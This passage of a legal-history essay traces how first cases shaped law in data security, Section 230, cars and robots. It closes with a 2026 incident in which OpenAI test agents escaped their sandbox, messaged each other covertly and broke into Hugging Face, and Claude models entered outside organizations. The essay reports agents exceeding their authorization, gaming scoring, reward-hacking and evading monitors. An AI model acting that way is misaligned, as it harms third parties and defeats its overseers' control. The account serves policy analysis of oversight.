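This is better evidence for the critics than a general complaint about settlements. The FTC had used similar language in its orders since 2005, and the language failed when a litigant made an appeals court examine it. The number of companies that had accepted the terms was weak evidence that they were lawful, just as a long line of courts that agree may only be following the first two. LabMD's fate also helps explain why it took so long for a company to force that review. It stopped its laboratory work in 2014, four years before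 it won, and blamed the cost of fighting the FTC.

The FTC responded by making its orders more specific. From 2019 they commonly listed safeguards such as encryption, access controls and employee training, and required a senior executive to certify compliance every year. The decision changed how the FTC wrote its standard but not the theory it had first used against BJ's.

### Letters, credit monitoring and lawyers

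Companies that discover a breach now hire lawyers and investigators, write to the people affected and usually offer them free credit monitoring. The routine grew out of these laws and lawsuits.

Many recipients have misunderstood or ignored the letters. A survey by a Berkeley law clinic, cited by Santa Clara County (2023), found that about 28% of recipients did not understand the possible consequences of a breach after reading a letter. Another survey, cited in the draft by Romanosky and colleagues, found that 44% of identity theft victims had ignored their notification letters. Frequent letters about minor breaches may make this worse by teaching people that they can safely throw them away, which would be consistent with Kesari's finding on low-risk breaches. The letters do help some people, because those who discover identity theft early tend to lose less.

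Credit monitoring has a similar problem. ChoicePoint offered it to 163,000 people, and fewer than 10% accepted. Monitoring also warns of a fraudulent account only after a thief has applied for one, whereas a credit freeze can stop a lender from opening the account. After Equifax's breach, a 2019 settlement let people who already had monitoring choose a cash payment of up to $125 instead. So many people asked for the money that the FTC warned they would receive far less and urged them to take the monitoring. Companies still offer monitoring partly because it costs them little when few people accept, and because some states now require it after certain breaches.

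An offer of free monitoring can also affect a lawsuit. In the Neiman Marcus case, the Seventh Circuit treated the company's offer as a sign that the risk to customers was real. Two years later, the Fourth Circuit refused to draw that inference, reasoning that doing so would discourage companies from helping people. The Fourth Circuit's approach seems better, because such offers had become so routine that they revealed little about any particular breach.

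Lawyers lead many breach investigations because a company can often withhold its communications with a lawyer, and documents prepared for expected litigation, from opponents in court. That protection is uncertain. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its investigators' report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

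For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about the effects of this practice. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements in writing, and sometimes not to write a final report at all. Lawyers may also limit who inside the company sees the findings. Companies have to tell their customers that a breach happened, but the possibility of a lawsuit gives them a reason to avoid recording why. The people responsible for preventing the next breach may then know less about the last one, and insurers have trouble learning which safeguards work. Interviews cannot show how much security suffers as a result, but the practice works against the habit that CERT's founders tried to establish after the Morris worm, of quickly telling others what had gone wrong.

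## First cases that were reversed, ignored or reinterpreted

The Morris worm and the ChoicePoint fraud are easy to find in the historical record partly because laws and institutions followed them. Later writers have little reason to mention a new harm that changed nothing. A list of famous first cases will therefore overstate how often a first case leads to a lasting rule.

People can greatly overestimate how often first cases leave lasting rules if they mostly remember the ones that did. Suppose 100 technologies each cause a new kind of harm, and the first case leaves a lasting rule for 20 of them. If people remember 18 of those 20 cases but only 8 of the other 80, then 69% of the cases they remember (18 of 26) left a lasting rule, compared with 20% of all first cases.

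A fair comparison would start from a list compiled without knowing what followed, such as accident reports or a court's docket. It would follow every case for the same number of years and apply the same definition of a lasting rule. Niblett and colleagues came fairly close to this for the economic loss rule, because they looked beyond the leading decisions.

Even the true share would not measure how much first cases matter, since legislators might have adopted the same rules without them. Measuring their effect means comparing similar places that faced the same harm but had a different first case or responded to it differently. Britain's failed forgery prosecution of two hackers allows one such comparison with the United States. First cases that did not last are also useful evidence, but a few examples cannot show how common they are.

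### Two trial courts and an act of Congress

Defamation law traditionally distinguishes publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is responsible for a libel it repeats even if it did not know the statement was false. A distributor, such as a bookstore or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. Judge Paul Matey, writing separately in the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), found a similar rule for telegraph companies. They ordinarily were not responsible for the messages they carried, but could be if they knew one was harmful.

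In 1991 a federal trial court in New York applied this scheme to an online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe*, apparently the first American case on whether such a service could be liable for other people's content. The case concerned an allegedly libelous statement in one of CompuServe's forums. CompuServe did not review what subscribers posted. The judge called the forum "in essence an electronic, for-profit library" and ruled for the company because it had not known about the statement.

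Prodigy, a competitor, promised families a service free of offensive messages and screened posts before they appeared. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued it over posts on one of its bulletin boards. In 1995 a New York state judge followed *Cubby* in basing liability on how much editorial control a service exercised, but reached the opposite result. The judge held that because Prodigy controlled its boards, it had the same responsibilities as a newspaper.

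Each ruling is defensible on its own, but together they meant that a service could reduce its legal risk by not looking at what its users posted.

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* bound no other court, but it alarmed lawyers and the online industry. Members of Congress introduced a bill in response a month later, and within nine months it became law as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from someone else. Another provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Most of the act aimed to keep indecent material away from children, so its supporters had a particular reason to dislike a ruling that penalized screening.

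### How *Zeran* became the national rule

Congress did not define "publisher," and the first appeals court to interpret Section 230, the Fourth Circuit, gave the word a broad meaning in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997). The dispute began six days after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, when someone posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The advertisement listed "Ken" as the contact for buyers and gave the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it.

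Zeran could not change his phone number because he ran his business from home. He called AOL, which promised to remove the post, but similar ones appeared over the next four days. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts, refusing to publish a retraction and failing to screen for new ones.

Under *Cubby*, Zeran would have had a strong argument, because AOL knew about the posts. He contended that Section 230 had ended only a publisher's liability and that AOL could still be liable as a distributor that had received notice. The court disagreed, holding that Congress had barred suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions," such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. The court considered distributor liability a kind of publisher liability.

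The judges relied on the statute's statement that the internet had flourished with little regulation, and they saw lawsuits as another form of regulation. They also reasoned that liability after notice would push a service to delete whatever anyone complained about, because deleting a post would cost less than investigating the complaint. Whoever wrote a post would remain liable, but nobody had identified who wrote the posts in this case.

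Other appeals courts were free to disagree, but almost all followed *Zeran*. The *Anderson* majority listed decisions from seven other circuits that took a similarly broad view, and the legal database vLex lists 346 cases that cite *Zeran*. Matey wrote that courts around the country "cut-and-paste copied" the opinion in the statute's first years. If he is right, the spread of *Zeran* resembles an information cascade much more closely than the spread of the economic loss rule does. But Matey is a critic of *Zeran*, and some courts examined its reasoning. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court considered Justice Clarence Thomas's objections to *Zeran* and replied that distributor liability is, in some ways, a subset of publisher liability.

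Thomas and Matey argue that Congress borrowed the word "publisher" from defamation law, where *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* had both recently distinguished publishers from distributors. On their reading, Section 230 reversed *Stratton Oakmont* but left *Cubby*'s rule about notice in place. Matey also points to the separate protection for removing objectionable material, which would add much less if the main provision already covered every editorial decision. A Florida Supreme Court justice adopted a narrower reading of Section 230 as early as 2001, in a dissent.

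This is a strong argument about what the statute meant in 1996, but it does not show that a narrower rule would have worked better. In 1998 Congress adopted a notice rule for copyright, under which a service that hosts infringing material can lose its immunity if it ignores the owner's complaint. Online services kept operating under that rule, so liability after notice was workable. But the rule also gave them good reason to remove material whenever someone complained, as the *Zeran* court had feared. Defamation complaints would probably have been harder to handle, because a service can rarely tell from a complaint whether a statement is false.

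*Zeran* may have lasted partly because online companies kept returning to court to defend it, while people injured by a post usually sue once. Two of the lawyers who had represented AOL were still writing about the immunity thirteen years later, in Carome, Jain and Coleman's *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* (2010). Congress also left *Zeran*'s reading of "publisher" alone when it added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

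### *Anderson* and the limits of the immunity

The Third Circuit followed *Zeran* in 2003 but reached a different result in *Anderson*, a suit over the death of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her a video of the "Blackout Challenge," which encourages people to choke themselves until they pass out, and she died trying it. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew other children had died the same way. A trial court had dismissed the suit under Section 230.

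The Third Circuit revived the case against TikTok, relying on a Supreme Court decision less than two months old. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had said that when platforms select and arrange other people's posts, they engage in their own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover because it applies only to information "provided by another." The court acknowledged that this might conflict with its 2003 decision, but distinguished that case because it had not involved recommendations and came before *Moody*.

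Matey agreed that the suit could continue but wanted to revive the old liability for distributors. The table compares the readings of Section 230. In it, "can be liable" means only that Section 230 does not block the suit. The plaintiff must still prove a claim under state law.

| What the service does | *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* | *Zeran* and courts that followed it | *Anderson* majority | Matey |
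|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a harmful post it does not know about | Liable only if it controls content like a publisher | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Leaves the post up after learning of the harm | Can be liable | Immune | Undecided | Can be liable |
| Recommends the post to someone who did not search for it | Question did not arise | Immune, in the Second and Ninth Circuits | Can be liable | Can be liable if it knew of the harm |

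Reactions to *Anderson* varied. The law professor Eric Goldman's *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024) objected to holding the wrong party liable and noted that the challenge predates the internet. Critics quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* argued that every service has to select and arrange posts, so the ruling would leave nothing for Section 230 to protect. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, by the privacy lawyer McBrien (2024), argued that the court had reached the right result for doubtful reasons.

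The critics overstate what the court decided. TikTok had conceded that its algorithm was like those in *Moody*, and the court suggested that it might treat a video found through a search differently. But its reasoning could expose social media companies to liability for most of what they do, because algorithms now select the posts that most users see.

The Fourth Circuit still applies the broad immunity it created in *Zeran* almost three decades ago, although another circuit has narrowed it. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* that Section 230 protected Facebook from a suit alleging that its algorithm had radicalized the man who attacked a Charleston church in 2015.

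### Bridget Driscoll and the motor car

On August 17, 1896, a car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London struck and killed Bridget Driscoll, a 44-year-old laborer's wife. Guinness World Records' *First person killed by a car* lists her as the first, although Mary Ward had died in 1869 after falling from a steam carriage.

The driver, Arthur Edsall, had been driving for three weeks and had not been told which side of the road to use, according to the BBC's *How the UK's first fatal car accident unfolded* (2010). He said he had been going 4 miles per hour and had rung his bell and shouted. One witness thought the car was moving as fast as a good horse could gallop. RoadPeace, a campaign group for road crash victims, reports that the jury returned a verdict of accidental death after a six-hour inquest and that nobody prosecuted Edsall or his company. The coroner hoped that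 such a death would never happen again.

The UK Parliament was relaxing the rules for cars when Driscoll died. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, dated three days before her death, freed light vehicles from rules written for heavy steam locomotives. It raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour, from 4, or 2 in towns. In 1903 Parliament raised the limit to 20 and introduced driving licenses, but most drivers did not have to pass a test. In 1930 it abolished the speed limit for cars but required drivers to carry insurance.

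Interwar London (2021), a history blog, explains that the 1930 law was based on the assumption that most drivers would choose a sensible speed. But casualties rose. The encyclopedia article *Road Traffic Act 1934* gives a toll of 7,343 deaths, half of them pedestrians, and 231,603 injuries. An association had also been arguing for pedestrians since 1929, though the main motoring clubs resisted further laws. In 1934 Parliament set a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas and made new drivers take a test.

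The inquest into Driscoll's death heard that the driver was untrained, almost four decades before Parliament required a driving test. Thousands of similar deaths, and organized protest against them, explain the change much better than her death does.

### Robert Williams and the factory robot

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, died in January 1979. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987), he had entered the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a robotic transfer vehicle hit him from behind and crushed him.

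His family sued Litton, which had built the system. They said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. In 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded them $10 million for negligence and breach of warranty. Litton then settled for less without admitting negligence.

That verdict might have started a body of law on robot safety, but the appeals concerned whether Ford had to reimburse Litton. Litton alleged that Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him enter while the system that shuts off the machinery was not engaged. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim. Workers' compensation law shielded Ford from suits over workplace injuries, so Litton could not pass on the cost of its own alleged negligence unless Ford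 had expressly agreed to pay. Later courts have cited the ruling in disputes involving a hospital, an airline and a maker of gym equipment.

Safety officials overlooked Williams's death as well. In July 1984, a year after the Williams verdict, a robot at another Michigan plant pinned a die-casting operator against a steel pole, and he died five days later. The CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* called this the first documented robot-related death in the United States. The agency may not have counted a storage vehicle as an industrial robot, or may not have known about the lawsuit.

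The later death, in 1984, had more influence because investigators based safety advice on it. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the federal workplace safety research institute, recommended fences with gates that stop the robot when opened, backup sensors and training specific to each machine. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, drew on that alert and a 1986 industry standard for its *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987). The guidelines described the 1984 death as the first identified in the country and did not mention Williams.

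Neither death led to a binding federal rule specific to robots. OSHA's *Robotics* page lists voluntary industry standards and general requirements, such as guarding machines and shutting off their power before repairs. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, by NIOSH researcher Layne (2023), now names the 1979 death as the first. Layne found 41 deaths over those 26 years. At least 24 occurred during maintenance, when a worker is likely to be inside the fenced area.

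### What may make a first case last

These cases suggest several conditions that may affect how long a first case matters, but these are hypotheses drawn from a few, mostly American cases. Driscoll and Williams are also famous as firsts, so even they cannot represent forgotten harms.

A decision seems more likely to last if an appeals court answers the new question in writing. *Zeran* gave later judges a rule to cite, whereas Driscoll's inquest and the Williams appeals produced no rule about cars or robots. In Popular Science's *The Secret History Of American Robot Law*, the law professor Ryan Calo describes an early ruling that a pilot remains responsible for watching the sky while the autopilot is on, which judges were still invoking in the 1990s. An early trial court ruling is more vulnerable to reversal, as happened in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. But an appellate decision may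 not last either, since Congress rewrote the damage offense at issue in *Morris* within four years.

First cases may also be less likely to last when they hurt people who can organize. *Stratton Oakmont* threatened an industry, while *Zeran* mostly hurt individuals who did not know one another. California's breach notification law is a partial counterexample, because it imposed costs on organized businesses and still spread to every state. Those businesses had won several concessions before it passed, which may have given them less reason to fight it afterwards.

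A legislature already working on the subject can act quickly. Congress was rewriting telecommunications law when the *Stratton Oakmont* judge ruled, so supporters of Section 230 had a bill to attach it to. No comparable effort clarified "authorization" in the CFAA, and courts disagreed about the word until *Van Buren*. But being ready to act does not determine what legislators will do, as in 1896, when Parliament was paying close attention to cars but wanted more of them on the roads.

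Repeated harm may matter most when the first case leaves no rule. More than 7,000 people a year were dying on British roads when Parliament passed the 1934 act, while Layne counted an average of fewer than two robot deaths a year. That difference could explain why legislators passed new laws on cars and OSHA never wrote a robot standard, though the general rules on machinery may also have seemed adequate. Where a rule already exists, repeated harm can strengthen it, as it did when each new suit against an online service gave another court a reason to cite *Zeran*.

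## The July 2026 OpenAI agent intrusion and the competing accounts of it

Officials are still deciding how to treat a more recent first case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools or computers to take a series of actions with little human direction at each step.

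### Why people treat it as the first

Agents had caused harm before. In 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database, and in April 2026 another coding agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. Agents had also escaped from isolated systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from one that April and sent a message, as a researcher had challenged it to do. It then went beyond the challenge by finding a way onto the wider internet.

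Anthropic's Claude models had broken into an outside organization during testing as early as April, before the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody noticed until Anthropic checked its records in July.

Most writers have therefore qualified the label "first." Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion one of the first *documented* cases of an agent driving a cyberattack, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agent it was. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) used "first publicly documented," Fortune (2026) used "first significant," and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used "first widely-reported." These qualifiers are accurate because much of what was new about the intrusion was the publicity it received.

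The deleted databases belonged to people who had let an agent into their own systems, which Hugging Face had not done. Nathan Calvin of the safety group EncodeAI told KQED that the intrusion was the first very big example of an escape that harmed a third party. Hugging Face also noticed the intruder and published an account of it, whereas the organizations that Claude broke into had detected nothing. Herbert Zinn's conviction became less well known than Robert Morris's for a similar reason.

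### What happened and when people found out

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting outside systems. They exploited previously unknown flaws in software that was supposed to limit their access, reached the internet and went on to Hugging Face.

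| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| April | A Claude model breaks into an outside organization's systems during a test | July 30 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet | August |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to the hacking test but advise that stopping it is not required | August |
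| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's main systems | July 16, with the attacker unknown |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects the agents' activity and connects it to Hugging Face | July 21 |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three intrusions | July 30 |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions by an autonomous agent system and says the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI's own alert came six days after the intrusion ended. The next day, its staff linked the alert to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21.

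The first announcements omitted many details. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI disclosed that agents had started leaving messages for one another during training in May. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. Staff then removed some of the agents' access, repaired the software, and resumed testing on July 7. The managers handling the outage did not realize that the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in late May.

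OpenAI also let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks.

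In July, both companies had said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR found that, within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained an answer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

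OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran tests for it, had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued anyway, while an unreleased model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

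### Three explanations and their remedies

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) sorted the early reactions into three explanations of how the intrusion happened, each of which suggests a different remedy.

One explanation was that OpenAI's models were impressively capable. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "quite mind-blowing" that agents had done all this by themselves. He thanked OpenAI and, in OpenAI's announcement, called for open collaboration and broad access to AI for everyone who defends computer systems. His company had a practical reason to want broader access. When its analysts submitted records of the attack to commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. The analysts had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on their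 own computers. Broader access would help future victims respond to an attack, but it would not reduce the chance of another escape.

Others thought the same abilities made the models dangerous. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, again called for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. A day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed a milder remedy in the AI Kill Switch Act, the power to shut a system down.

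Security specialists tended to blame OpenAI for containing its models badly. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." If that is right, the remedies are more ordinary: mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies run their tests, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

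Klonick favors the containment explanation and worries that OpenAI's description leads legislators away from it. The July announcement called the incident "unprecedented" and described models "hyperfocused" on their goal that went to extreme lengths. In her view, this language made the apology also serve as an advertisement. She does not claim that OpenAI staged anything, and she quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's blunt rejection of the idea that the attack was marketing. News coverage went further than OpenAI had. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used a phrase that does not appear in the company's announcement.

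She is concerned about framing because, she argues, whatever mechanism legislators choose first will be hard to replace. She cites website cookie notices as a weak remedy that has persisted. Breach notification laws only partly support her argument, because states kept the letters to consumers but later added notice to regulators.

### What the August reports add

The detailed reports, published after Klonick wrote, confirm much of what she suspected. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning had not covered these tests. It estimated that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could also make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack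 infrastructure in the same test.

The reports also suggest that the power to shut down a model would not have been enough, because someone first has to recognize that the agent is doing something dangerous. OpenAI could have ended the test on June 27, when the alert reached its staff, but they saw no reason to.

Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" is less accurate. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and got out by exploiting flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Her phrase describes Anthropic's case much better, because its test machines had an open connection and Claude used basic methods to get into the three organizations' systems.

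Containment also does not explain why the agents kept going. The Decoder reports that safety researchers at METR want investigations into the "motives" behind such behavior and how training produced them. Many of the OpenAI agents recognized in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized." A few refused to take part, which suggests that the setup did not make the behavior inevitable.

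On July 30, Anthropic said its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to behave as its developers intend. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. It now thought the models had been reckless and might have interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation.

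An experiment that Anthropic described in the same post gives some support to the view that training matters. Its researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behavior, but not that it did so at OpenAI.

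OpenAI suspects a similar cause. It found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In its August account, OpenAI still calls the incident a "warning shot" about AI capabilities, but it also says the incident should never have happened and lists the signs that staff missed. The August account is closer to Klonick's explanation than the July announcement was.

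Poor containment and badly behaved models are therefore compatible explanations, and the evidence supports both. But the evidence on containment comes mostly from OpenAI. Outside researchers could study what the agents did, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, as Greenblatt (2026) acknowledges in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

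### The comparison with the Morris worm

On August 3, Bruce Schneier asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab." Two days later, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, made a similar comparison at a security conference and called the intrusion a "watershed moment," according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026).

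People have used the comparison to argue for both responses to the worm. Schneier's question suggests prosecution. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose commentary cites Joyce, wants communities that can respond quickly to rogue agents, as CERT did for the internet. It warns against banning whole categories of experiments.

The two cases are similar in some ways. In both, the people who started the experiment apparently did not want to damage anyone's computers, but misjudged how it would spread. Outsiders had to deal with the results before they knew who was responsible.

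But Morris was one student who wrote every instruction in his program, including the ways it would break into computers. OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack a test target, and the agents chose Hugging Face. No person is known to have made that decision. Knowledge of the danger was also spread among several groups of employees. As in the Uber case, this makes it harder to show that any one person had the mens rea for a crime.

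The damage was different too. The worm stopped thousands of computers from working. OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers but, according to the company's timeline, accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to the test. Joyce's claim makes sense as a judgment about what the intrusion revealed, but much less sense as a judgment about the harm it did.

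The public may also learn less about this intrusion than about the 1988 worm, because anyone with an infected computer then had a copy of the worm to study. Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened on its own systems, but OpenAI holds the records of what the agents wrote and did before they reached them.

### Why California's law did not require a report

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. KQED explains that the term covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face intrusion did neither. The law also excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running.

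The rationale for both limits depends on tests staying inside the laboratory. A developer that looks for dangerous behavior in a controlled test will often find it, and reporting every such result could overwhelm the state or discourage testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill, and signed this one after its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, softened it to overcome industry resistance. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, though he expects to do more.

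California's older breach notification law could have applied to Hugging Face but not to OpenAI, whose agents broke in. Even if the frontier AI law had covered the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it only to the state.

Because developers have no duty to report such intrusions, nobody knows how often they occur. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Their competitors may have had better containment, may not have checked for failures, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

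### Official inquiries

Apart from the lawsuits that followed, official responses have mostly been information gathering. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Delangue later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

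By August 4, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the breach. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that these records included any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. By sending such a letter, attorneys general can keep open the option to sue when they know more, without accusing the company of breaking the law.

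The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the AI Act on August 2, after the intrusions at Hugging Face and the three organizations that Claude had entered. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had voluntarily published insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

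The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Proceedings, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, could begin in December or slip to January.

The AI Act exempts research, which creates much the same difficulty as California's exclusion for safety tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. If the Commission proceeds, its first decision on agents may depend on how it defines research. That definition could matter more to later cases than the details of this intrusion, because companies do much of their most dangerous testing before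 they release a model.

### What the laboratories now disclose

Meanwhile, the two companies have begun to develop their own practices. Within nine days, Anthropic copied the most useful part of OpenAI's response, which was public disclosure, and urged other laboratories to search their own records. It notified its evaluation partner and began contacting the three organizations three days after it identified the intrusions, and published its account three days later. OpenAI also kept searching, and told the owners of several other online services that its agents had used accounts there.

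Both companies have also accepted the idea of outside investigators. Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent METR review. OpenAI's terms show how limited such a review can be. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it said the report noted any important omissions. Unlike the NTSB, which did not need Uber's invitation to investigate, METR relied on an invitation. It admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

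Other changes concern what happens inside the companies. OpenAI has written clearer rules on who must hear about a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of practices:

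- Check that the sandbox is sealed before each test.
- Confirm that the task is possible to complete.
- State which systems are off limits, as an instruction and not as a description of the setup.
- Monitor the model during the test and stop it if it goes beyond those limits.

Outside partners may need such rules as much as the laboratories do. On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

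All of these practices are voluntary, and the companies adopted them while regulators and the press were watching closely. OpenAI published its detailed account three weeks after the attorneys general told it to preserve evidence. If plaintiffs use these reports against them, the AI companies may become as cautious about putting findings in writing as companies that suffer data breaches.

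## The first court rulings and lawsuits over AI agents

Two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute over an AI shopping agent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first circuit court ruling on how federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act apply to AI agents. The court did not discuss the intrusion, but it described an agent as "a tool, not a person," which affects who could be responsible when an agent breaks into a computer.

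### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon. It takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow such agents in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself to websites. Identification would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

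On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case ends. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks and, with users' consent, sent promotional messages through Facebook. The court held that Power broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but still needs the bank's permission to enter. Chesney likewise reasoned that Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not authorized that access.

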